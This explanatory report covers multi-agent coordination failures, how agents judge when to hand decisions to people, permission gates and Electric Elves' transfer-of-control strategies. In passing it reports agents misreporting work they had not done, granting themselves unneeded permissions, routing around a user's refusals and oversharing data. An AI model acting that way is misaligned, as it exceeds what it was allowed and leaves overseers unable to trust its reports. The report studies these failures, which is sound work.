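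If a person needs a minute to check each flag, the 116 flags take almost two hours, or about six and a half minutes for each real problem found. That time is well spent if each problem would otherwise waste an hour of a crew's time. The greater danger is that people will stop taking the flags seriously, because about 84% of them are false. That is close to the 86% false-alarm rate in the intensive-care unit that Wilkins and colleagues used as a warning.

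Detecting more of the real problems hardly helps. If the members caught all 20, still only 17% of the flags would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise that share to almost two-thirds.

A team member can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before raising a flag. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans are stuck and will never finish. The other 980 are healthy and take ten minutes on average, and 37% of the healthy plans running at any moment are still running ten minutes later.

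| Members flag a plan after | True flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | 133 | 13% |
| 30 minutes | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 40 minutes | 20 | 18 | 53% |

With the longest wait, more than half of the flags are real, but each stuck plan has held up its crew for 40 minutes before anyone is told. The longer wait makes flags more accurate but loses some of the early warning that was the reason for looking at symptoms.

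Members could instead raise a flag only when two symptoms appear together. If two checks had the error rates of the first example and made mistakes independently, requiring both would produce about 16 true flags and 10 false ones. But real symptoms are rarely independent. A role that takes slightly longer than usual to fill will also make the plan late, so one harmless delay can set off both checks.

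### What a member can't see

The three crews counting on the same truck would show none of the three symptoms, because every role is filled, everyone has a task, and each plan is on schedule. A symptom appears only when one crew takes the truck and the others fall behind. Flags based on these symptoms can therefore reach a person before a plan fails, but often not before the conflict has harmed the team's work. This is weaker pre-emptive help than the 2004 argument seems to imply.

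Limited knowledge also causes false alarms. In a team that passes roles as tokens, a member whose token has run out of hops knows only that the members the token reached didn't take the role. Another member might have accepted it. Members also can't tell when their flags have a common cause, so one broken-down truck may lead a dozen crews to each report a late plan.

A member could ask its colleagues for more information before raising a flag, but that takes time and messages. In 2002, Scerri and colleagues had not yet determined how much a proxy needs to know about its team member and the surrounding situation. They tried to use as little of this information as possible.

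### Symptoms in language-model teams

Some problems of language-model teams correspond to the symptoms from 2004, but others have no counterpart.

| Problem | Closest symptom from 2004 | What one agent can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled subtask | a role nobody can fill, or a late plan | nobody has claimed the task, or a question has gone unanswered |
| Loop | a late plan | its log contains the same action and result again and again |
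| Duplicated work | none | usually nothing |
| Contradictory results | none | usually nothing until somebody combines the results |

A member with no task matters less in a team of language models than in a team of aircraft, because an idle model uses no tokens, whereas an idle aircraft burns fuel. Impossible tasks matter more, because they are the clearest case of a role nobody can fill. The Hugging Face incident showed that noticing an impossible task helps only if the agent then tells a person.

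Cemri and colleagues provide the best-known figures on how often different failures occur. Six experts read 150 records of teams at work, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and used them to define 14 kinds of failure. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems, which worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The percentages for the 14 kinds add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of all runs. (The same applies to the 2.8% given earlier for agents that lost part of their context.)

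The most common failure, at 15.7%, was repeating completed steps. Failing to recognize that the task was finished made up another 12.4%. Both make work run longer than expected, so a time limit might have drawn attention to more than a quarter of the failures. But in 6.8% an agent went ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification, in 6.2% the team stopped too early, and in 1.9% an agent ignored what another had told it. These failures can easily go unnoticed because an agent that guesses or stops early seems to be on or ahead of schedule.

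The runs used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some used weaker ones. Newer models probably get stuck in loops less often, but more recent tests suggest that they still have trouble with failures that no agent can see in its own work.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs.

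Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its work and the other acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance when a question went unanswered. An agent can notice an unanswered question more easily than a broken promise, because its partner works in a separate copy of the code. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the combined program.

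Agents can have a long and friendly conversation and still fail to coordinate. Two agents each had to add an option to the same function, and they exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about who would edit which lines. Both had good reason to believe they were coordinating well, but one had stated the wrong default value for an option and the other never corrected it. Khatua and colleagues think a single message about the value would have prevented the failure.

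Agreement between agents can also be misleading. In a rerun with GPT-5.5 that CooperBench (2026) published in May, 32% of the pairs in one setting had identical code at the end because the agents had copied each other's changes until only one feature was left. A check that treated matching results as a sign of health would have missed this failure.

Mediratta and colleagues likewise found that agents generally passed the tests for their own tasks while the combined program failed. Telling agents they had a colleague made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the lost performance. Agents often discussed the right topics but read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

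A second agent's review may not help much. *Loop Engineering* warns that a reviewer with the same premises and context as the builder may repeat the builder's conclusion. It also warns against letting agents certify their own success on weak evidence. For example, a server's reply that it has accepted a request to install new software doesn't prove that the new software is running.

### How well do such flags work?

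Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms these symptoms would cause in a working language-model team. That would require knowing how often they occur in successful runs, and Khatua and colleagues labelled them only in failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes its categories as a basis for early detection, but it also studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the failures that occur among agents with private information but makes no claims about how often they occur.

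The accuracy of automatic labelling gives a rough idea of how well an agent could detect coordination failures. Cemri and colleagues' labelling model found 77% of the failures that human experts had found, and about one in six of its labels was wrong. Khatua and colleagues' model agreed with experts in 48 of 50 cases. But both models labelled finished runs, and Khatua and colleagues' model also had both agents' messages, both sets of changes and the test results. An agent that must decide during the work, with only its own part of the record, will probably do worse.

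A team's messages can give early clues that coordination is failing. Khatua and colleagues found that 29.4% of pairs had conflicting edits when agents opened with a message about their plan, compared with 51.5% when they didn't. Pairs without conflicts also sent about two planning messages for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.3. An agent could become suspicious if nobody has shared a plan or if the team is asking many questions relative to planning messages. However, these clues mostly concern who edits which lines, and being able to send messages reduced conflicting edits without making the pairs significantly more successful.

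Agents can make hidden problems easier to detect by exchanging things their partners can check, such as the exact first line of a shared function instead of a promise to write it. They can also combine their work early and test the result. When Mediratta and colleagues gave the single agent the tests for both tasks, its success on the clashing tasks rose from 62% to 98%. But such tests must come from someone who knows what both agents are supposed to do, and there may be no such person when two people assign work independently.

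## How can an agent tell that a decision should not be its own?

An agent that notices a possible problem still has to choose between dealing with it and handing the decision to a person. Some of the best early evidence on this choice comes from Electric Elves, a system that ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that an early version of the system cancelled a meeting with the division director by mistake, and volunteered Tambe for a talk he was unwilling to give.

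### Four reasons to hand a decision over

Friday made both mistakes by generalizing from too few examples, but each mistake shows a different reason to ask a person. Cancelling the director's meeting had bad consequences, and in the other case only Tambe knew whether he wanted to speak. The table shows how these two reasons and two others apply to the burning city.

| Reason to hand over | Example | What would remove the reason |
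|---|---|---|
| The agent is likely to be wrong | predicting how fire will spread in an unusual building | more skill |
| A mistake would be costly or irreversible | ordering a crew to knock down a wall | a way to undo the mistake |
| A person has information the agent lacks | the mayor's office knows that the hospital is empty | passing the information on |
| The agent lacks the authority | choosing which of two buildings gets the only truck | permission from someone entitled to give it |

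According to Scerri and colleagues, some earlier systems handed over control whenever the agent was uncertain, and others did so when a mistake could cause serious harm. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide because it doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that is 60% sure which sandwich its user wants can order one without asking, but an agent that is 95% sure a burning building is empty should probably ask before it sends the searchers elsewhere.

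Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also separate how critical a task is from how easily someone can reverse it. For example, someone can reverse drafting an email but not sending it. They add subjectivity, which is how much success depends on preference. A person usually has to specify what counts as success in a very subjective task, however capable the agent is.

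### The hand-over threshold

The chance of a mistake and its cost fit into one calculation. Suppose asking a person costs c, mostly in that person's time, and a wrong action costs w. A correct action costs nothing, and for now the person always gives the right answer. If the agent has probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p)w on average. Asking is cheaper when

c < (1 − p)w, which is the same as p < 1 − c/w.

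The hand-over threshold is therefore 1 − c/w. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

| Cost of a mistake | Hand over if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 2c | 50% |
| 4c | 75% |
| 10c | 90% |
| 100c | 99% |

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

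Suppose w = 4c, which puts the threshold for acting at 75%, and the agent is overconfident by 10 points. In a case it would get right 70% of the time, it estimates 80%, so it acts. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 4c = 1.2c, whereas the loss from asking would have been c. An agent that is underconfident by 10 points estimates 70% in a case it would get right 80% of the time, so it asks. It loses c, whereas the expected loss from acting would have been 0.2 × 4c = 0.8c.

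Neither error does much harm at these values, but overconfidence becomes much worse as the stakes rise. If a mistake causes a loss of 100c, an agent that is right 90% of the time but feels certain will act, with an expected loss of 10c.

The person may also be wrong. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) accounts for this by giving the person a probability q of being right. The expected loss from asking is then c + (1 − q)w, and the threshold for asking falls to q − c/w. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as asking (w = 4c) and the person is right 90% of the time, the agent should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 65%.

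An agent can account for missing information in this calculation only if it knows that the information is missing. An agent that has never heard about the evacuation may be 95% sure that the hospital needs a truck, and it will see no reason to ask.

Whether a decision needs a person's authority doesn't depend on p, so decisions that need it require a separate rule. Setting w extremely high would make the agent ask nearly every time, but it would still act alone if it became confident enough.

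### What thresholds do language models use?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

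In the main test, the prompt also included a figure for how reliable a simple statistical rule was in such cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half of its cases.

The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over most cases even if it were always right. Thresholds also differed widely within the same model family. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above GPT-5-mini's.

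None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts gave no costs. But if a company replaced one model with another, its staff could suddenly get far more or far fewer questions, even though the instructions hadn't changed.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the stated accuracy from the prompt and measuring how often the model still handed over the decision. They then worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The method is indirect because it assumes that a model responds to its own estimate of its accuracy as it would to a figure in the prompt.

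An agent's average calibration, the match between how sure it is and how often it is right, can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80% and its real accuracy 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. A team would have to check calibration separately for each kind of decision it wants to leave to an agent.

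In another test, six of the models faced dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. They handed over between 68% and 100% of these cases, and the reliability figure made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that the models recognized that such dilemmas are uncertain. If so, the result gives little assurance that models will hand over decisions they lack the authority to make, because a model that became sure of its answer might stop asking.

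### Can models learn to apply the right threshold?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of asking, gave them more room to reason, or did both. The table shows how often the models made the choice with the lower expected penalty, given the reliability figure in the prompt.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
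| With the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until it could also reason about them. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on responses that used the reliability figure from the prompt to calculate the expected loss from acting, then compared it with the loss from asking. The trained model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which its training had not covered.

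But the trained model had been told how accurate it was. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake was four times as bad as asking. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When a mistake is 50 times as bad as asking, the model should ask unless its accuracy is above 98%, so any figure from 75% to 85% leads to the same choice. When a mistake is four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, so the choice depends on the exact figure.

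So the model had learned to apply the formula but not to estimate its own chance of being right. For routine decisions, a team could estimate that chance from records of how similar decisions turned out. But it will rarely have such records for an unusual conflict between plans, which is when it most needs to know whether to ask a person.

### Can agents predict their own failures?

The evidence is less encouraging for longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of each model then inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

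| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models' estimates were too high, but a more serious problem is that they were similar for successes and failures. A programmer could correct a uniform overestimate by subtracting a fixed amount, but that would not help the threshold separate successes from failures. Given one successful and one failed attempt, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the successful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex.

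A statistical correction almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's average overconfidence, but it can't make the model better at telling success from failure. The corrected estimates would mostly lie near the overall success rate of 35%, so with w = 4c the agent would hand over nearly everything. That would be a smaller loss than the average of 2.6c from acting, but it would leave people with nearly all the work.

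Kaddour and colleagues also asked for confidence estimates during the work. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts and GPT's during 71%, but the drops were about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would interrupt people during most of its attempts, whether or not those attempts were going wrong.

Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed attempts that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The change lowered all of GPT's estimates about equally. With Claude and Gemini, it seemed to lower the estimates more for failed attempts than for successful ones, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

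Asking a different model is not a reliable remedy either. For 87% of tasks, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. An agent may therefore still need to ask a person even when all its teammates share its confidence.

These tasks were hard, and newer models probably succeed at more of them, which would narrow the gap if their estimates stayed the same. Other methods use the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers instead of asking it how sure it is. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that corrects these probabilities, sets thresholds for a chosen error rate and sends the remaining cases to a person. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) explains that such scores are related to real errors, but that a threshold is unreliable without this correction, which calibrates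 the scores against actual results.

### Deciding during the work

Shaikh uses these probabilities to let an agent decide, while it is still working, whether to pass the task on. In his design, a small model passes the task to a stronger model, but the same reasoning could apply to passing it to a person.

The small model starts with an estimate of its chance of success and updates it at every step. One piece of evidence is how evenly its probability is spread over possible next words, since an even spread can be a sign of trouble. Suppose the chance starts at 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2. If a certain kind of spread is twice as common in failing attempts as in successful ones, seeing it once halves the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Seeing it again lowers the chance to 27%. The program has to use past attempts with known results to learn how much weight to give each signal.

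After each step, the model can hand over or continue, so choosing when to hand over is an optimal-stopping problem. Handing over now gets help sooner, but another step may show that the model doesn't need any. To find the best rule, a program starts at the last step, where the threshold is q − c/w, and works backwards. At each earlier step, it compares the loss from handing over now with the loss from taking one more step and then choosing as well as possible.

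Shaikh's simulation shows how much the option to wait matters. An attempt has 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.002 for each step, 0.15 for a hand-over and 1 for a wrong answer. The small model succeeds 60% of the time and the strong one 90%. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below 75%, which is the strong model's 0.90 minus the hand-over penalty of 0.15.

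A short-sighted rule that compares handing over now only with finishing the whole task starts with a threshold of about 83%. Under this rule, the model hands over 62% of tasks at the first step, before it has learned much about them. The optimal rule keeps the threshold between 2% and 8% until the last step, because each extra step requires few resources and the model can still hand over later. Under the optimal rule, the model hands over 40% of tasks in total, yet 96.0% of answers are right, compared with 93.4% under the short-sighted rule.

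Even the optimal rule depends on calibration. Shaikh shows that, with the threshold at the point where both choices have the same expected loss, the extra loss per decision is at most w times the average error in the estimated chance of success. When he made 30% of the failing attempts produce the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from about 95% to 86%, and the model handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%. An agent that starts asking fewer questions may therefore have become worse at noticing its mistakes.

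Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62% of the tasks alone and the larger one 81%. Together they solved about 75%. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. This took 30% less computation than a method that let the small model finish each task before deciding whether to hand it over.

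This was one test with two fairly small models, and it did not include the optimal rule. Still, the estimates distinguished successes from failures better than those in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. This may be because the tasks were shorter, or because Shaikh fitted the estimates to known results instead of asking a model for an estimate.

The larger model solved only 56% of the tasks that the small one had failed. So q should come from the helper's record on difficult cases like those it will receive, not from its overall record. When the helper is a person, c also has to include the time they need to understand half-finished work and what the team loses while it waits.

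### Rules that don't rely on the agent's judgement

A fixed rule can require an agent to ask a person, however confident the agent is. Users of Electric Elves could set constraints on what Friday did. Some constraints prohibited it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Five minutes before a meeting, if Friday had already told the other participants whether its user would attend, another constraint required it to ask the user instead of acting alone.

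Users could forbid or require particular actions and situations. Friday's planning program rejected any plan that had any chance of breaking a prohibition or failing to meet a requirement. If a user had forbidden everything Friday could do in some situation, the program also ruled out that situation and any earlier action that might lead to it.

Scerri and colleagues proved that their method finds the best plan that obeys these constraints. The guarantee applies to Friday's model of the world, so it can fail in practice if, for example, Friday has the wrong location for its user. Even if a constraint ensures that Friday asks the user, the user may not answer.

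Today's equivalent is a permission gate, a check in the software around a model that blocks certain actions until a person approves them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they recommend permissions that expire when the task ends and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. In a large team, this would stop a permission meant for one agent from spreading to hundreds.

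A gate guarantees that a protected action won't happen without approval only if the agent can't perform the action another way or approve it itself. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one person reported that after they had refused several requests, the agent carried on with a different approach, and they couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and answer permission requests themselves, and found that they granted permissions their tasks didn't need. Strict instructions nearly eliminated this, but also made the agents refuse many permissions they did need.

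A gate also does not guarantee that the person has thought about the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not shown what the action would do. Some users accepted the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

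Better approval requests would help people decide. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests show only the raw command, which people without technical knowledge usually can't judge. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends showing the software's reason for the warning before the agent's description of the command, because an agent may describe a dangerous command in reassuring words.

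Asking people less often also matters, because if each of 1,200 agents reached a gate once an hour, people would receive a request every three seconds. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents continue uninterrupted when the stakes or the uncertainty are low, which means using something like the hand-over threshold to decide when a gate should apply.

### When every step is allowed but the total is not

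An early version of Friday once postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, and no single delay did much harm, but together the delays were a serious nuisance to everyone else. The later version could effectively postpone the same meeting no more than three times.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a language-model agent that shared calendar information. Every step was permitted, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent shared more in total than the user had agreed to. When a check tested whether each step suited the task, 20 of 60 runs still went over the limit. A check that kept a running total prevented all the violations without blocking any of the legitimate comparison runs. A second model never went over the limit, even without a check.

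Somebody has to decide what to count, though. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that its rules could handle single actions fairly easily, but that harmful combinations of plausible actions were harder. Running the rules took little computing time, but writing them, allowing for legitimate exceptions and checking the results took much more effort.

Some leaks of private information don't show up in the record of any one run. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. If it chooses meeting times based on those private reasons, each proposal looks harmless, and the leak appears only when someone compares its choices across different situations. The researchers prove that a check limited to one run at a time can't detect such a leak without also flagging harmless runs.

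In a team, even a simple total may depend on the actions of many members. Suppose each fire crew may call in one truck from the neighbouring district without asking. If 30 crews each call one, every crew has obeyed its rule, but the district may have no trucks left. A dispatcher who receives all the calls can count them and ask a person before the tenth truck leaves. If the crews call the neighbouring stations directly, no crew can tell from its own request that they have called so many trucks that somebody else should decide.

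## What should the team do while it waits for an answer?

An agent can ask the right person the right question and still do harm if nobody answers. The assistants in Electric Elves caused harm at first by waiting indefinitely for an answer, and later by giving up too soon.

Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would reach a meeting on time. If it didn't warn the others that its user would be late, they waited in the meeting room, but if it postponed the meeting unnecessarily, it disrupted everyone's day. Friday could estimate its user's location, for example from a GPS device, but it had to guess what the user intended.

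### Waiting forever, and giving up after five minutes

The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes how, when the user was likely to arrive late, Friday suggested a remedy, such as a five-minute delay, and asked whether it could make such decisions alone in future. A learning program turned the answers into two decision trees (sets of branching rules), one for choosing the remedy and one for deciding whether to ask.

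Five people tried this for two weeks. One user's Friday stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user let it make every decision. Another user's Friday kept making errors because the user tended to choose a different remedy for each meeting, and that user didn't let it decide anything.

The decision trees covered when to ask but not what to do if nobody replied, so Friday waited indefinitely. Colleagues arrived at the meeting and waited for news from Friday, which was still waiting for its user to reply. The researchers then had Friday act alone if it got no reply within five minutes. This worked better, but when the agents began running around the clock, David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the five minutes had run out. The time limit also contributed to the mistake of volunteering Tambe for a talk.

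The five-minute limit was plausible, since users at their workstations took five minutes on average to answer. But if a user who hasn't yet answered is equally likely to do so in each minute, 37% of the questions that Friday had learned not to decide alone would still be open after five minutes. Users whom Friday contacted on a handheld computer took an hour on average, which would leave 92% open.

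The Friday agent that postponed one meeting almost 50 times made a different mistake. Its decision tree could not plan ahead, so it never compared many short delays with one long delay, which would have bothered people much less.

In their retrospective *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall that they designed the project to study coordination among software agents and had not anticipated several problems, including adjustable autonomy.

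### Planning who decides, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence planned in advance that sets who holds a decision, for how long, and what the agent does to gain time if no answer comes. They write each strategy as a string of letters. H means a human gets the decision, A means the agent decides, and D means the agent takes a delaying action, which has some downside but slows the growth of the team's losses. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes.

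| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | decides at once |
| H | asks the person and waits without limit |
| H(5)A | asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
| HDHA | asks, gains time if no answer comes, keeps waiting, and finally decides |
| ADH | tries to decide, gains time if it is too busy, then asks |

A delaying action in the office usually meant postponing the meeting. In the burning city, a dispatcher might send the only free truck to a crossroads from which it can reach either of two burning buildings. The detour adds a minute, but the truck is already moving while the commander chooses between the buildings.

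Asking someone who is excellent but hard to reach is less risky when the decision can be reversed. Without a time limit, one unanswered question can hold up the whole team.

### What a strategy is worth

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues need four inputs:

- Decision quality, Q(t), is how much a decision made at time t is worth on average, including the harm from possible mistakes.
- Response probability, P(t), describes how likely the person is to answer at each moment.
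- Wait cost, W(t), is what the team has lost by time t because nobody has decided. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, when the full damage is done.
- A delaying action has a price, d, and a value, v, which is the amount of time it gains.

The hand-over threshold described earlier used a fixed cost of asking. Here, much of that cost depends on when the answer comes.

If the person holds the decision throughout, the expected utility of the strategy, which is its average worth, is

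EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

For each moment at which the answer might come, the formula subtracts the wait cost up to that point from the quality of the decision, then multiplies the result by the probability of an answer at that moment. It then adds up the results for all the moments.

If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the sum stops there and gains a second part:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

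Q_H is the quality of the human's decision, Q_A is the quality of the agent's decision, and S(T) is the probability that the human hasn't answered by time T.

### When to take the decision back

Suppose a meeting is about to start and Friday doesn't know whether to postpone it. The user's decision is worth 10 on average and Friday's is worth 6. The user has the same chance of answering at every moment and takes five minutes on average, so the response rate is 0.2 a minute.

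If the team loses 0.5 for each minute it waits, it loses 2.5 over the average wait. Waiting as long as it takes is therefore worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, compared with 6 for acting at once. Taking the decision back never helps. After ten minutes of silence, the team has lost 5, which Friday can't recover by acting. The answer is still five minutes away on average, so waiting for it loses another 2.5 but leads to a decision worth 4 more than acting now.

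Usually, though, each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the last. Colleagues hardly mind waiting for one minute, but after 20 they may leave. Suppose the penalty for waiting t minutes is 0.05t², which is 0.05 after one minute, 5 after ten and 20 after 20. The average penalty for waiting without limit is again 2.5, because the average of t² is 50. This strategy is therefore still worth 7.5, but Friday can now do better by limiting the wait.

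To find the best limit, compare what a little more waiting costs with what it gains. At time t, the wait cost grows by 0.1t a minute. Waiting gains the response rate times the difference in quality, which is 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 a minute. The two are equal when

0.1t = 0.8, so t = 8 minutes.

The user answers within eight minutes 80% of the time. The average quality across the user's answers and Friday's own decisions is about 9.2. Subtracting an average of about 1.2 for the wait gives the strategy a value of about 8.0.

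| Strategy | Steady wait cost, 0.5t | Accelerating wait cost, 0.05t² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| H(5)A | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| H(8)A | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| H(20)A | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| H | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A five-minute limit does well in the right-hand column, but it does badly if the agent's decision is dangerous. Suppose Friday can only guess whether to cancel when it acts alone, and a wrong cancellation is so harmful that its guesses are worth −20 on average. The difference in quality is now 30, and the best limit rises to 60 minutes. The strategy is worth 7.5 with that limit but −1.7 with a five-minute limit, because Friday then has to guess more than a third of the time.

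The easiest way to make short time limits safe is therefore to give the agent something harmless to do when they expire. If Friday can postpone the meeting instead of cancelling it, and this raises the value of its decision from −20 to 6, the best limit falls from an hour to eight minutes. The cautious defaults described earlier, such as suspending a plan instead of cancelling it, also make short limits safe for a fire team. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts also ends in a pause, which can be reversed.

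A time limit can also be so short that asking is a formality. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent gave its peers 40 seconds to object. People who take five minutes on average to answer would reply that quickly only about one time in eight.

### When waiting forever is right

Under the first of three lemmas in the paper, the agent should eventually take a decision back if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected loss from waiting indefinitely from then on exceeds the difference between the person's decision quality and the agent's.

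In the example with the accelerating cost, this happens after three minutes. Waiting indefinitely from then on would cost 4 on average, which equals the difference in quality. But the best time to act is at eight minutes, because Friday can wait a little longer and still act if no answer comes. The option to wait had the same effect in Shaikh's simulation, where a small model did better by not handing over too early.

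The lemma also implies that if the losses from waiting grow steadily and the person is always equally likely to answer, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, however long the silence lasts. After an hour, its situation is the same as at the start, apart from losses it can't undo.

This depends heavily on the assumption that silence contains no information. Scerri and colleagues consider it a reasonable approximation for users who move around. But a person who hasn't answered for half an hour is probably not at their desk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user is at a workstation and would take five minutes to respond on average, and a 10% chance that they are away and would take an hour on average. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that they are at the workstation has fallen to 59%. With the steady cost of 0.5 a minute and the same qualities as before, Friday should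 take the decision back after ten minutes instead of never.

### Gaining time

If the agent takes a delaying action at time Δ and an answer comes at a later time t, the total cost is

W(Δ) + [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] + d.

The first term is what the team has already lost. The bracket is what it loses afterwards, with the clock turned back by v, and d is the price of the delay. (One formula in the running text of the paper reverses the signs in the bracket. The version here agrees with the paper's list of equations.)

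Suppose that after five minutes without an answer, Friday announces that the meeting will start 15 minutes later than planned. The penalty for the attendees' wait so far is 0.05 × 5² = 1.25, and they go back to their desks until the new time. If the user answers 20 minutes after the original time, the attendees have waited another five minutes, which adds another 1.25. The disruption adds 2, for a total of 4.5. If Friday had not postponed the meeting, the total would have been 20.

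Friday could also postpone the meeting as soon as it asks. The next table compares the two approaches with not postponing. In each case, Friday decides for itself if the user still has not answered eight minutes after the latest starting time.

| Price of the delay | No delay | Delay at once | Delay after five minutes of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

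With a delay penalty of 2, delaying immediately does slightly more harm than good, but waiting five minutes before delaying is clearly worthwhile. In 63% of cases the user answers within those five minutes, so Friday avoids the penalty.

By the second lemma, a delaying action is worth including only if it reduces the expected loss from waiting by more than the loss the action itself causes. Scerri and colleagues found that such actions help most when the person is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer soon. The meeting example follows the same pattern. Before subtracting the loss it causes, an immediate 15-minute postponement has a benefit of 0.1 if the user typically answers in one minute, because the answer would have come soon anyway. The benefit is 2.6 if the typical time is ten minutes, but only 0.9 if it is an hour, because the answer will probably not come even with the extra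 time.

If one delay helps, more may help too, but the best number depends on the wait costs, response probabilities and decision qualities. By the third lemma, any number of delaying actions is optimal for some combination of these. In an office, each delay usually causes more trouble than the last, because people mind a third postponement much more than the first. When the wait cost is accelerating, a delay also slows its growth, so the next delay reduces it by less.

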